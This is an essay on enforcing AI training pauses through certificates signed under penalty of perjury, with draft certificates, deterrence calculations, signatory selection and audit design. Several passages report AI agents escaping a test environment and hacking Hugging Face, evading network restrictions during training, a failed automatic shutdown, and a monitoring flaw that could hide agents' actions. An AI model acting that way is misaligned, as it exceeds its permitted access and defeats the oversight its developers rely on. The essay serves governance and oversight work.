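Employees abroad are harder to punish. The federal perjury statute applies to statements signed outside the United States, and the 1976 law provides wording for them that expressly refers to American law. But prosecutors still have to arrest the defendant. Germany does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States, and Oliver Schmidt, the Volkswagen manager sentenced to seven years, could be arrested because he had traveled to Florida. An engineer who signed a false statement and stayed in Germany would have much less to fear from an American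 court.

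## What would the certificate say, and who would sign it?

A signatory could honestly swear that no computing job above a stated size had changed the weights of listed models between two dates, and that the company's record of its jobs was complete. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic published about their pauses in August and September 2026 is too vague to swear to. The chief executive should sign, and so should the people who run the chips, lead the training, guard the weights and pay the bills, since a training run would be hard to hide from all of them. Hiding one gets easier as AI systems take over research work, because fewer employees then know anything they could report.

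### The wording of the 2026 pauses

The pauses followed break-ins by AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running code and using other tools. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shortened the quoted phrase to "deployment-focused" training.

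A prosecutor could hardly prove such a statement false, because it depends on what the company intended. A developer can train a model for months before deciding whether to release it, and can call it a research model until then. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack fits that description. OpenAI's report on the attack, quoted by CyberScoop, describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the company's models, but "not intended for public use". Only a small number of employees used it. The August pause, read literally, would have allowed OpenAI to keep training it.

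OpenAI also kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" (reinforcement learning) on hold. This description is more useful because staff would know which run it was and the company could name it to a regulator in confidence. But a developer could cancel that run, start three slightly smaller ones and still truthfully say the largest never began. OpenAI gave no upper limit for the "smaller-scale training" that went on, and other research and product work also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

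The August announcement is most precise about the earlier step OpenAI took right after the attack, when it halted inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Whether a run can execute code depends on how engineers set it up, so an engineer could swear to it.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the same events more loosely, referring to a pause in "certain frontier training" and to "certain larger" runs for future versions of Astra, its most capable model. That description would be true whichever runs OpenAI had paused. The one dated fact in the post that someone could swear to is that OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

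In September, OpenAI announced a broader halt after an agent got around network restrictions during training. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models". It is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, pre-training could continue, because a model learning to predict text uses no tools. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) gives that interpretation and notes that OpenAI had not explained which other models it was pausing or whether only tools with internet access counted. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company mentioned reinforcement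 learning and internal inference when it announced the restart, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that pre-training had never stopped.

Even the dates are uncertain. A pause that ended on 1 October after 11 days must have begun on 20 September, the day of the incident. But OpenAI wrote that it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause everything else. An engineer who swore that all the work had stopped on 20 September might have been wrong by several days.

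Anthropic's pause has similar problems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments on models it had not yet released "for several weeks". An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which the model attempts them and is scored. By 31 August "the majority" of reinforcement learning had resumed. People can disagree about which environments are higher-risk and what counts as a majority.

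An earlier freeze at Anthropic would have been much easier to certify. In April the company stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and someone had to re-certify each repaired environment before it could enter another training run. An engineer with a list of approved environments can swear that a run used only those. Approval didn't guarantee quality, since Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from its automated monitors.

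The companies wrote these statements to inform the public, so it would be unfair to judge them as affidavits. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on both pauses, notes that neither company was pausing fully. A lawyer who wanted signatures would have to replace the wording with something like this:

| Published wording | What a person could swear to |
|---|---|
| "latest models intended for deployment" | No job changed the weights of the listed models or of any copy |
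| "our largest planned frontier RL run" | The named run did not start, and no other run exceeded a stated size |
| "certain frontier training" | The jobs on an attached list stopped at the times shown |
| "tool-use (defined broadly)" | No job let a listed model run code, browse the web or send data to a network |
| "higher-risk" environments | Every environment in use was on the list approved on a stated date |
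| "several weeks" | From one stated hour to another |

### Defining prohibited training

Training changes a model's weights and inference leaves them alone, so a change in the weights is a natural test. Size can be calculated:

operations = number of chips × seconds × operations each chip completes per second

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days the chips could complete about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would forbid any run that used all the chips for more than about three days.

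A size limit alone would miss smaller runs that improve an existing model. Scher and Thiergart used a limit on pre-training as a stand-in for risk, and warned that future agreements might need to cover later stages of training. Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, can add abilities with a small fraction of the original computing. The rules of a pause should therefore also list the most capable existing models and forbid changes to their weights.

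A signatory can't swear in advance that a training run will not produce a given ability, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. Astra already existed when OpenAI determined on 7 August that it might have reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. This makes it hard to define prohibited training by what the model can do, even though dangerous abilities are the reason for most proposed pauses.

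Exceptions based on purpose are risky too. Most people would want to exempt safety research, but developers do much of it inside their main training runs. In August OpenAI described adding alignment techniques, which make a model behave as people intend, to more stages of its reinforcement learning. The same run could make a model both more honest and more capable, so an exemption for safety work might cover nearly all training. Limiting each exception by size, whatever its purpose, would be safer.

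Reinforcement learning creates another loophole. Much of its computing is inference, used to generate the model's attempts at tasks. A developer could therefore collect millions of scored attempts during a pause and use them to adjust the weights the day after it ended. The drafts below count those attempts as training.

### Two model certificates

The numbers in these drafts are illustrative. Schedule A lists the models that nobody may train, Schedule B the permitted exceptions, Schedule C all computing jobs, and Schedule D the executive's checks. The chief executive's certificate could read:

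> I am the chief executive of [company]. This certificate covers the period from 00:00 UTC on 1 March 2027 to 00:00 UTC on 1 April 2027.
>
> 1. The company did no prohibited training. No job or group of related jobs trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. No job trained a model in Schedule A, or a copy or descendant of one, except as Schedule B shows.
> 2. Training means changing a model's weights. It includes generating a model's attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning, even if the weights change later.
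> 3. The company includes its affiliates, contractors and automated agents, and anyone who trained a model for its use, on owned or rented computers in any country.
> 4. Schedule B lists every job that fine-tuned a Schedule A model for a customer or repaired a fault in one already in public use. No such job used more than 10²³ operations, and together they used less than 10²⁴.
> 5. Schedule C is a complete record of the company's computing jobs and accounts for at least 99% of its available chip-hours.
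> 6. Before signing, I took the steps described in Schedule D, which also names everyone who declined to sign and everyone the company replaced as a signatory.
> 7. If I learn that any of this is wrong, I will tell the regulator within two working days.
>
> I declare under penalty of perjury under the laws of the United States that statements 1 to 6 are true.

An engineer's certificate would use the same definitions and period:

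> I manage [the system that assigns jobs to chips at a named site].
>
> 1. I did not start, approve or help with any prohibited training, and I gave no automated agent permission to do so.
> 2. The part of Schedule C marked with my name is complete. I did not delete, split or relabel a job to hide its size or purpose.
> 3. I know of no prohibited training by anyone else at the company and no false entry in Schedule C.
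> 4. I cannot vouch for the following jobs or systems, for these reasons: [list, or "none"].
>
> I declare under penalty of perjury under the laws of the United States that this is true.
>
> [Or: I decline to sign statement __. I may explain why to the regulator in confidence.]

The executive's first statement is about the company and is not qualified by "to my knowledge," so the regulator can act against the company whenever the statement is false, without proving what anyone knew. The law still protects executives who were honestly mistaken. Engineers swear without qualification to their own actions and records, but only to the best of their knowledge about other people's work.

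Statement 4 gives an honest engineer a place to record doubts. Someone who runs one cluster may not know what happens at another, and should be able to say so without refusing the whole form. The form includes the option to decline because of the Fifth Amendment.

A company has less protection than an employee. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate itself a breach, and that inspectors could presume the refusing party was hiding something worse, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Under a milder domestic version, inspectors would visit the company within days of an unexplained missing signature but would presume nothing against the employee.

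Monthly certificates suit a long pause, but OpenAI's September pause was short enough to fit between two of them. Signatories should therefore also sign a certificate when a pause starts and another when it ends. The first would list the jobs the company stopped and the exact time it stopped each one. The second would be due before any restart, whereas OpenAI disclosed its October restart about three weeks afterward.

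For each job, Schedule C would record who or what started it, who approved it, how many chips it used and for how long, and a fingerprint of the model before and after. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file of weights, and changing even one weight changes it. Fingerprints can show that a listed model is unaltered, but someone could still have trained a copy. The company should keep these records for at least five years, the usual time limit for federal prosecutions.

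The 99% in statement 5 comes from what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", in which a developer shows what its chips were doing and argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. If 1% of the hours are unexplained for the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, that is enough time for about 10²⁴ operations. This is a tenth of the limit for new models, but it equals the whole monthly allowance for exceptions. Unexplained hours should therefore count against the allowance, or a developer could use them for forbidden fine-tuning every month.

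### How much must a signatory have known?

Suppose four people at a company each sign a false certificate. The research director ordered a forbidden training run and had it recorded as inference for customers. The head of the cluster noticed the odd pattern and suspected the truth, but asked no questions. The chief executive didn't open the schedules and had seen no sign of trouble. The finance chief checked the bills, asked sensible questions and got convincing lies.

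| Knowledge standard | Who is liable | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge: the signatory knew the statement was false | Research director | Cluster head, chief executive, finance chief |
| Recklessness: the signatory saw a serious risk that it was false and ignored it | Research director, cluster head | Chief executive, finance chief |
| Reasonable inquiry: the signatory failed to make proper checks, or knew anyway | Research director, cluster head, chief executive | Finance chief |
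| Strict liability: the statement was false | All four | Nobody who signed |

A law that required actual knowledge would let the chief executive benefit from his own laziness. The cluster head might also escape liability, unless a jury treated his deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as the judge in the Davis-Besse case allowed jurors to do.

Strict liability has the opposite fault of punishing honest mistakes. Anthropic tries hard not to train its models on their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, because doing so might teach them to hide it. In spring 2026 it discovered that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its runs, after engineers misconfigured some of the software. If a pause had forbidden such training, every signatory would have sworn falsely in good faith, and strict personal liability would have given the staff who found the error good reason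 to keep quiet. Sensible people would also refuse to sign, leaving the job to people who were desperate or badly advised.

Recklessness is a reasonable compromise, and Congress considered it before settling on knowledge for section 906. But a recklessness standard rewards people for not looking. The cluster head who examined the data and noticed a possible problem would be liable, while the chief executive who never looked would not be.

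A pause law could apply different standards to different parties. It could reserve prison for signatories who know that a statement is false, and define knowledge to include taking steps to avoid learning the truth. A signatory who didn't make a reasonable inquiry would pay a personal fine. In the example, the cluster head and the chief executive would both owe this fine, because ignoring an obvious warning falls short of a reasonable inquiry, while the finance chief would owe nothing. The company would pay whenever its certificate was false, whoever was to blame.

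The law should list the minimum checks, so that honest signatories know when they have done enough. The executive might have to review the largest jobs, question each engineer who signed, compare the chip records with electricity and cloud bills, and get a written answer to every discrepancy the auditor raised. Developers are beginning to produce other records that would help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued on 28 September that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These documents concern whether a run is safe, not whether a pause allows it, and nobody would write one for a secret run. But if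 the chip records showed a large job with no safety documents, the executive would have an obvious reason to ask about it.

### Who would be in a position to know

Scher's proposal of five or more signatories from different divisions is a good start, but the choice of divisions matters. Cluster operators see how many chips a job uses, for how long, and under whose account. They may not know which model a job is training, but they can often tell that it is training, because the chips in a large run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas inference for customers needs much less. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because so much of it is inference.

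Training leads know which model is being trained, how and why. They would be the most valuable witnesses, but they are also the most likely to have taken part in a violation. Security staff control access to the weights and can see someone copying a listed model to an unfamiliar site. Finance staff see payments for chips, electricity and rented computing, including computing at sites the cluster operators don't know about, though the bills may arrive weeks later. A cover story would have to satisfy all three groups and the cluster operators. Recording a training run as inference might fool the finance staff but not a cluster operator who checked the network traffic.

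The chief executive should sign because they can stop a run and demand answers from everyone else. Developers could also have the chair of their internal safety review sign. At OpenAI, the reviewing body would be the Safety Advisory Group, which may review decisions about each stage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The group's members would know about the runs that staff had submitted and could swear that they had approved no others.

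Baker and colleagues draw on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six separate ways to verify rules on large-scale AI computing. One relies on security features inside the chips, one on devices that intercept data passing between chips, and one on sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The technical methods need much more research before anyone can rely on them, but whistleblowing and interviews could start with little preparation.

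Staff can also help with both of the problems that Baker and colleagues distinguish. An inspector has to check that a developer used its declared computing as claimed, and that it has no undeclared computing elsewhere. A sensor on a known cluster helps only with the first problem, whereas an employee may have heard about another cluster. The weakness of whistleblower programs is that they depend on "the number and loyalty of accomplices", and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. But Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with governments determined to cheat. Loyalty to an employer is probably weaker than fear of a hostile state, so both methods should work better against a company.

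Certificates would make the interviews more useful. An inspector could compare a cluster operator's signed account with a training lead's and ask each about the differences. The regulator could also let employees who don't sign read the entries in Schedule C that concern their own work and report errors in confidence, without the employer learning who had looked.

A company might still fill the required jobs with people it had kept in the dark. The regulator could counter this by also drawing signatories at random. Suppose 200 employees work on training and computing, ten of them know about a secret run, and the regulator picks 20 of the 200 each month. The chance of picking at least one of the ten is:

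1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 66%

With a fresh draw each month, the chance of asking somebody who knows rises to about 96% after three months, though that person could still lie. Random selection would also make refusal less isolating, because management could not blame the employee for volunteering.

### When agents do the research

These calculations assume that training a model takes a fair number of people. If AI agents prepare the data, write the code, start the run and watch it for faults, perhaps only two employees need to know about it. If two people know instead of ten, the chance that a monthly draw of 20 includes at least one of them falls from 66% to 19%. The required signatures from cluster operators and training leads would also be weaker evidence, since those employees could truthfully swear that they knew of no violation.

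Agents can also act without orders. An agent told to raise a model's score on programming tasks might fine-tune a listed model because that was the quickest way. Nobody would have lied about it, because nobody would have known. The executive's draft certificate therefore includes automated agents in the definition of the company, which makes the company answerable for what they do. The engineer swears only that he or she didn't give an agent permission to do this.

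Developers do not always find out promptly what their agents have done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the hack until a week later. An executive who signed a certificate during that week could honestly have sworn that every agent had stayed inside its test environment. In the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed and staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face attack, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

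The Straits Times, which reported that figure, said the review was still under way, so further discoveries were possible. Under a pause, each discovery of forbidden training would require someone to correct an old certificate. Signatories should therefore wait a few days after each period ends before signing, so that staff can examine the logs, and the duty to correct should last as long as the company has to keep its records.

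The same newspaper reported that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An engineer who swore that the logs were complete would have been relying on that flawed system. Anthropic acknowledged that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional controls on access and monitoring.

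Limits on what agents can do would restore some of the lost accountability. Every job could have a named human owner, and the scheduling software could refuse to start a large job, or any job that used the weights of a listed model, until two people had approved it. If a forbidden run happened anyway, either somebody approved it or somebody failed to maintain the limits, and investigators would know whom to ask. Instructions to an agent are also usually written, so a manager who directs one to carry out a secret run probably leaves a record that a hint in conversation would not, unless the agent or the manager can delete the log.

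Developers could extend their existing monitoring to unapproved training. OpenAI's August system examines agents' actions for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Unapproved training is not on that list, but an agent that started it would often need chips or weights it had no permission to use.

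Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate an agreement, which they think is probably feasible for current systems with a few years of research. Agents that refused to start a forbidden run, or reported it, could replace some of the human witnesses. But a developer planning a secret run could train its agents to cooperate.

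## Would the risk of punishment outweigh the gain from a secret training run?

The risk of punishment probably wouldn't outweigh the gain if enforcement stayed as weak as it has been under Sarbanes-Oxley. Someone would have to discover the false certificate, and the authorities would then have to punish the person who signed it. Each has only a modest chance of happening, so the chance of both is small. A higher chance of discovery would deter more people than longer prison terms, and that chance depends mainly on audits, computing records and whistleblowers.

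### The deterrence condition

The threat of punishment deters a signatory who weighs only costs and benefits when:

p × q × S > G

Here p is the chance that someone discovers the false certificate, and q is the chance that the signatory is punished if that happens. S is what the signatory loses if punished, with prison and a ruined career converted into money. G is what the signatory gains by signing falsely instead of refusing, such as keeping the job and any rise in the value of company shares.

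The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about crime standard. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), a person commits an offense if he expects more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker combined discovery and conviction into a single probability. Separating them helps here because auditors and insiders affect the probability of discovery, p, while the probability of conviction, q, depends on prosecutors, juries and how clearly the pause defines prohibited training.

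As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a false signature is worth $20 million to an executive, punishment would cost him $50 million, the chance of discovery is 30%, and the chance of punishment after discovery is 20%. His expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $3 million, so he signs. To deter him, the punishment would have to rise to about $333 million, or the overall chance of being punished would have to rise from 6% to 40%, for example through discovery in 80% of cases and punishment in half of those. Even the 20% chance of punishment after discovery may be too high, given how rarely prosecutors have charged anyone with false certification.

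Only the ratio of G to S matters, so deterrence doesn't change if greater wealth makes both ten times larger. Becker pointed out that people who could earn more outside prison lose more from a sentence of a given length. A founder with billions might well pay $333 million to avoid five years in prison, but his shares could also gain far more than $20 million from a successful secret run. An engineer may be easier to deter. If she would gain $2 million by signing and lose $10 million if punished, p × q has to exceed only 0.2.

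The condition leaves out what discovery costs even if no punishment follows. Calling that loss R, and counting only the additional harm from punishment in S, the condition becomes:

p × (R + q × S) > G

If discovery alone would cost the executive $30 million in lost pay and reputation, his expected loss in the example rises from $3 million to $12 million. A chance of discovery slightly above 0.5 would then deter him, even if prosecutors still punished only one case in five. He would lose some of that $30 million for breaking the pause even if he had signed nothing, so not all of this deterrence comes from the certificate.

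### Certainty and severity

Doubling p, q or S has the same effect on the basic formula, but research on ordinary crime suggests that people respond to them differently. *Deterrence*, a review by Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One explanation is that an arrest can damage a person's standing with friends, family and employers, whatever the sentence. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by NIJ, the US Justice Department's research arm, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

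Nagin relies on five studies that he considers convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors began seeking much longer sentences for gun crimes, with no apparent effect on gun homicides. Two studies followed young people as they reached the age at which adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. Neither found a convincing fall in offending, although young men in one study did think they were more likely to go to jail. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a comparable group, but the extra years in prison probably cost more than the prevented crimes would have. The fifth study was a randomized trial in which many people who owed court fines paid when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail.

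For a training pause, this suggests that a few months in prison that a signatory thinks likely would deter him more than 20 years that he thinks he will never serve. The offenders in these studies were mostly young men, people with serious criminal records and debtors, so the results may not carry over to executives. Executives have more to lose from an arrest, which makes certainty more important, but they also have lawyers who can tell them how rarely anyone goes to prison.

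Becker showed that people who respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity must, on his theory, like taking risks. Someone who dislikes risk would find a small chance of a severe punishment worse than a large chance of a mild one, if the expected punishment were the same. Founders of AI companies may well like risk, while an engineer with a family and a mortgage may well avoid it. A pause law that relied on long prison sentences could then frighten the engineers but do little to deter the people who decide what to train.

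Legislators still tend to choose severity because they can double a maximum sentence by changing one number, whereas doubling the chance of discovery takes auditors, inspectors and money. Becker saw the same pattern in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain and America, where the law punished convicts harshly but caught few offenders. He also mentioned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when they find the punishment excessive, in which case raising S lowers q.

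### How refusals raise the chance of discovery

A signature requirement can increase p, because a signatory who knows about the run may refuse to sign. Suppose each such signatory has only a 5% chance of refusing to sign a false certificate, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of signatories who know about the run.

However, colleagues rarely decide independently. If pressure silences everybody half the time, and each person has a 10% chance of refusing the rest of the time, the average refusal rate is still 5%. But extra signatories help much less than if people decided independently, and no number of them can push the chance that at least one refuses above 50%.

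| Signatories who know of the run | At least one refuses, if they decide independently | At least one refuses, if pressure silences everyone half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 30 | 79% | 48% |

The 5% is a guess, because the known cases are too few to give a rate. Brian Markus refused to sign at Aerojet Rocketdyne, while Weston Smith at HealthSouth and Prasoon Goyal at Davis-Besse objected and then signed.

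If every refusal led to discovery, 30 signatories under shared pressure would raise p in the executive's example from 0.3 to about 0.64. His expected loss from punishment alone would be about $6 million, far below his $20 million gain. Counting the $30 million he would lose on discovery even without punishment, his expected loss would be about $25 million, and he would do better to cancel the run. Refusals could therefore deter a secret run, but only if a regulator follows up each one and discovery would hurt the executive even without punishment.

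### What a full set of signatures tells an outsider

Thirty signatures are also evidence for people who cannot see inside the company. Suppose an outsider starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that a developer is breaking the pause, and that a compliant developer obtains all 30 signatures 98% of the time. If the signatories decide independently, a developer in violation obtains all 30 about 21.5% of the time. After seeing a full set, the outsider should put the chance of a violation at:

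(0.10 × 0.215) ÷ (0.10 × 0.215 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 2.4%

Under shared pressure, a violator gets the full set of signatures 52% of the time, and the chance of a violation after a full set falls only to about 5.6%. Either result is useful, but neither would satisfy a rival deciding whether to keep its own training paused. The signatures are even weaker evidence if the developer doesn't tell most signatories about the training run. If 10 of the 30 know and decide independently, the chance of a violation after a full set is about 6.4%.

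A missing signature is much stronger evidence. On the same assumptions, it raises the chance of a violation from 10% to 81%, or to 73% under shared pressure. But those assumptions include a 98% chance that a compliant developer collects every signature, which requires that fewer than one innocent signatory in a thousand declines. That is hard to believe of careful engineers. If 1% of innocent signatories declined each time because they were unsure of a record or disliked the wording, a compliant developer would lack at least one signature 26% of the time. A missing signature would then raise the chance of a violation only to about 25%, so the regulator would depend heavily on the explanations that the draft engineer's certificate allows.

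### After the first false signature

An engineer who signs a false certificate in March has less reason to refuse in April. Signing again adds little to her punishment if the truth comes out, because investigators would find both certificates together, and refusing draws attention to the one she has already signed. The 79% chance of a refusal therefore cannot be compounded from month to month, since anyone who was going to refuse would probably have done so at the start.

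The economist Stigler (1974) pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief who would lose his hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. He concluded that penalties have to rise with the size of the offense, so that an offender always has something to lose by going further. A pause law could do this by increasing the total penalty with each false certificate and each additional amount of forbidden computing.

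But a penalty that grows every month also makes it more expensive to confess. Leniency for early correction would solve this if signatories who came forward before investigators asked paid a low, fixed penalty. The leniency would have to be very generous when enforcement is weak. The executive in the example expects to lose $3 million by keeping quiet, so he would not accept a certain penalty of $10 million for confessing. If p × q were 0.4, silence would cost him $20 million on average, and the same offer would be attractive. Leniency can't make up for poor detection, because people seek it out of fear of being caught.

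Limiting the best terms to the first person who confesses would add some pressure. American antitrust prosecutors have long made this kind of offer to members of price-fixing cartels. If ten employees know about a secret run, each has to worry that a colleague will confess first, which raises each employee's estimate of p, the chance of being caught.

The obvious way to abuse a leniency policy is to finish the run, keep the improved model and then confess. Only individuals who did not order the run should therefore be eligible, and signatories should have to hand over the relevant records to qualify. The company should still pay its fine and lose the model. It would probably keep some of what its researchers learned, so a confession is much more useful if it comes early.

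### Scapegoats and willful ignorance

Executives might shift blame onto junior signatories. A research director could have cluster engineers sign the detailed records, then claim they had misled him. At Davis-Besse, prosecutors charged nobody above middle management. If an executive expects juniors to take the blame half the time, his own q halves, and so does his expected loss.

Punishing the wrong people also weakens deterrence among junior employees. Stigler argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because someone who may be punished anyway has less reason to obey the law. An engineer who expects to be blamed for any violation gains little by being honest. The draft certificates would give junior employees some protection, because the executive swears for the whole company and the job records show who approved each run. Leniency would also help, since junior employees could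 trade proof of their instructions for immunity.

Some executives would protect themselves by not finding out whether their company was doing a secret training run. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003), a law-review comment, argued that Congress should punish recklessness as well as actual knowledge, and that this would make companies' reports more accurate and cheaper to verify. A personal fine for skipping the required checks would be easier to enforce, because the records would show whether the executive had done them.

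With a $5 million fine, a p of 0.3 and a q of 0.9, an executive who didn't check the computing records would expect to lose $1.35 million. That is plenty to make someone with no part in a secret run spend a day checking them. It would not deter the person who ordered the run, who already knows what the records contain.

### Who really pays, and who leaves

A fine deters a signatory only if he pays it himself. In New York's cybersecurity cases, the companies paid, not the officers who had signed. Suppose that $30 million of the executive's $50 million loss is money and the rest comes from prison and disgrace. If the company reimburses the money, his expected loss falls from $3 million to $1.2 million.

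A law could ban reimbursement and insurance for these fines, but a developer could get around the ban by paying signatories more in advance. A large allowance for "compliance responsibilities" would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary raise. The ban is still worth having, because an executive cannot be sure that the company will keep an informal promise after a scandal, a change of management or a bankruptcy. The ban shouldn't cover legal fees, because innocent engineers need a proper defense and few could afford one against a federal prosecutor. The company could pay the lawyers and recover the money from anyone a court convicted. It is harder to compensate someone for time in prison, which is the best argument for keeping some prison time among the penalties.

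Individuals could not pay a penalty that matched the harm. Friedman (1981) quotes a rule from the legal scholar Richard Posner, under which the best penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of imposing it. If a secret run did $1 billion of harm and p × q stayed at 0.06, the penalty would be almost $17 billion. Only the company could pay that much, so personal penalties have to work alongside corporate ones.

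Honest staff might also leave rather than risk wrongful prosecution. If each signature carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistaken punishment costing $50 million, signing every month would cost an innocent person an average of $60,000 a year. A well-paid engineer might accept that for a raise. At one in 1,000, the average would be $600,000 a year, and many would look for another job. The people who stayed would probably be less scrupulous. If each person's chance of refusing fell from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 30 refused would drop from 79% to 26%.

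The objection is much weaker if only a deliberate lie can lead to prison. Resignations would also give regulators some information. If four cluster engineers resigned in the week before certificates were due, a regulator would want to talk to them.

### Paying people to report

Rewards affect the other side of the condition by making honesty more valuable. The executive in the example gains $20 million by signing and expects to lose $3 million, so a reward of just over $17 million for reporting the run would change his mind. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied an emergency order could owe $10 million a day, or $100 million after ten days. A whistleblower who received 18% of that would get $18 million, which is enough. Engineers would need a smaller reward, since they usually gain less from the run.

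Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the fine can encourage them to delay reporting. If the fine grows by $10 million a day, an employee entitled to 18% earns another $1.8 million for each day they wait, provided no colleague reports first. To discourage this, the percentage could fall each day after the employee learns of the run. No one should collect a reward for a run they ordered. Someone who signed one false certificate under pressure is a harder case, but immunity without a reward seems a reasonable compromise.

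Even a large reward may not persuade employees to report a secret run if they expect retaliation. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whoever is right, such fear makes employees less likely to tell an auditor about a secret run, so a pause law would need to state plainly which disclosures are legal.

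### What audits could discover

Unless someone refuses to sign, certificates raise p only if somebody compares them with evidence that the signatories don't control. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits of AI developers into four levels, and the lower two could not detect an undisclosed training run. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks with a system and largely take the company's word for the rest. At the next, they spend months gathering direct evidence and can catch carelessness or selective reporting, but they still assume that the company isn't deceiving them.

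Auditors could expect to find a major secret run only at the third level or above. For the third, they would need continuous access over several years, the right to examine all the company's activities, and reliable accounts of how it used its chips. The fourth level adds tamper-resistant hardware records, unannounced inspections, and bounties for employees who report unaccounted-for computing, and is meant to catch even fairly small hidden runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither level feasible yet, but thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

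By one estimate, an audit at either of the upper levels would cost several million dollars a year. That is small compared with the cost of the training it would monitor, so access is a more likely obstacle than money. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside groups would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can often approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff the teams talk to. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will work inside OpenAI for four months, but the company may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

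Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, since its parent organization has sued OpenAI. The assessments were also designed to study risky behavior by models, not to enforce a pause. But auditors working under the same terms would struggle to find a secret run, because the company could keep them away from the people who knew about it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. They also suggest random checks of computing logs, which would make it riskier for a company to clean up only the records it expected to show.

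### Auditors who depend on the developer

An auditor can find evidence of a secret run and still not report it. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. Some plants paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

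The researchers randomly chose half the plants and assigned each an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team made unannounced visits to repeat measurements, and each reading had a 20% chance of being rechecked. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, even among auditors working under both the old and new systems at the same time, so the system mattered more than the auditors' characters. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution.

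Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to recheck than training. A second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later, but a finished training run leaves only logs, bills and a file of weights, so rechecks under a pause would depend on rules that stop developers from deleting records.

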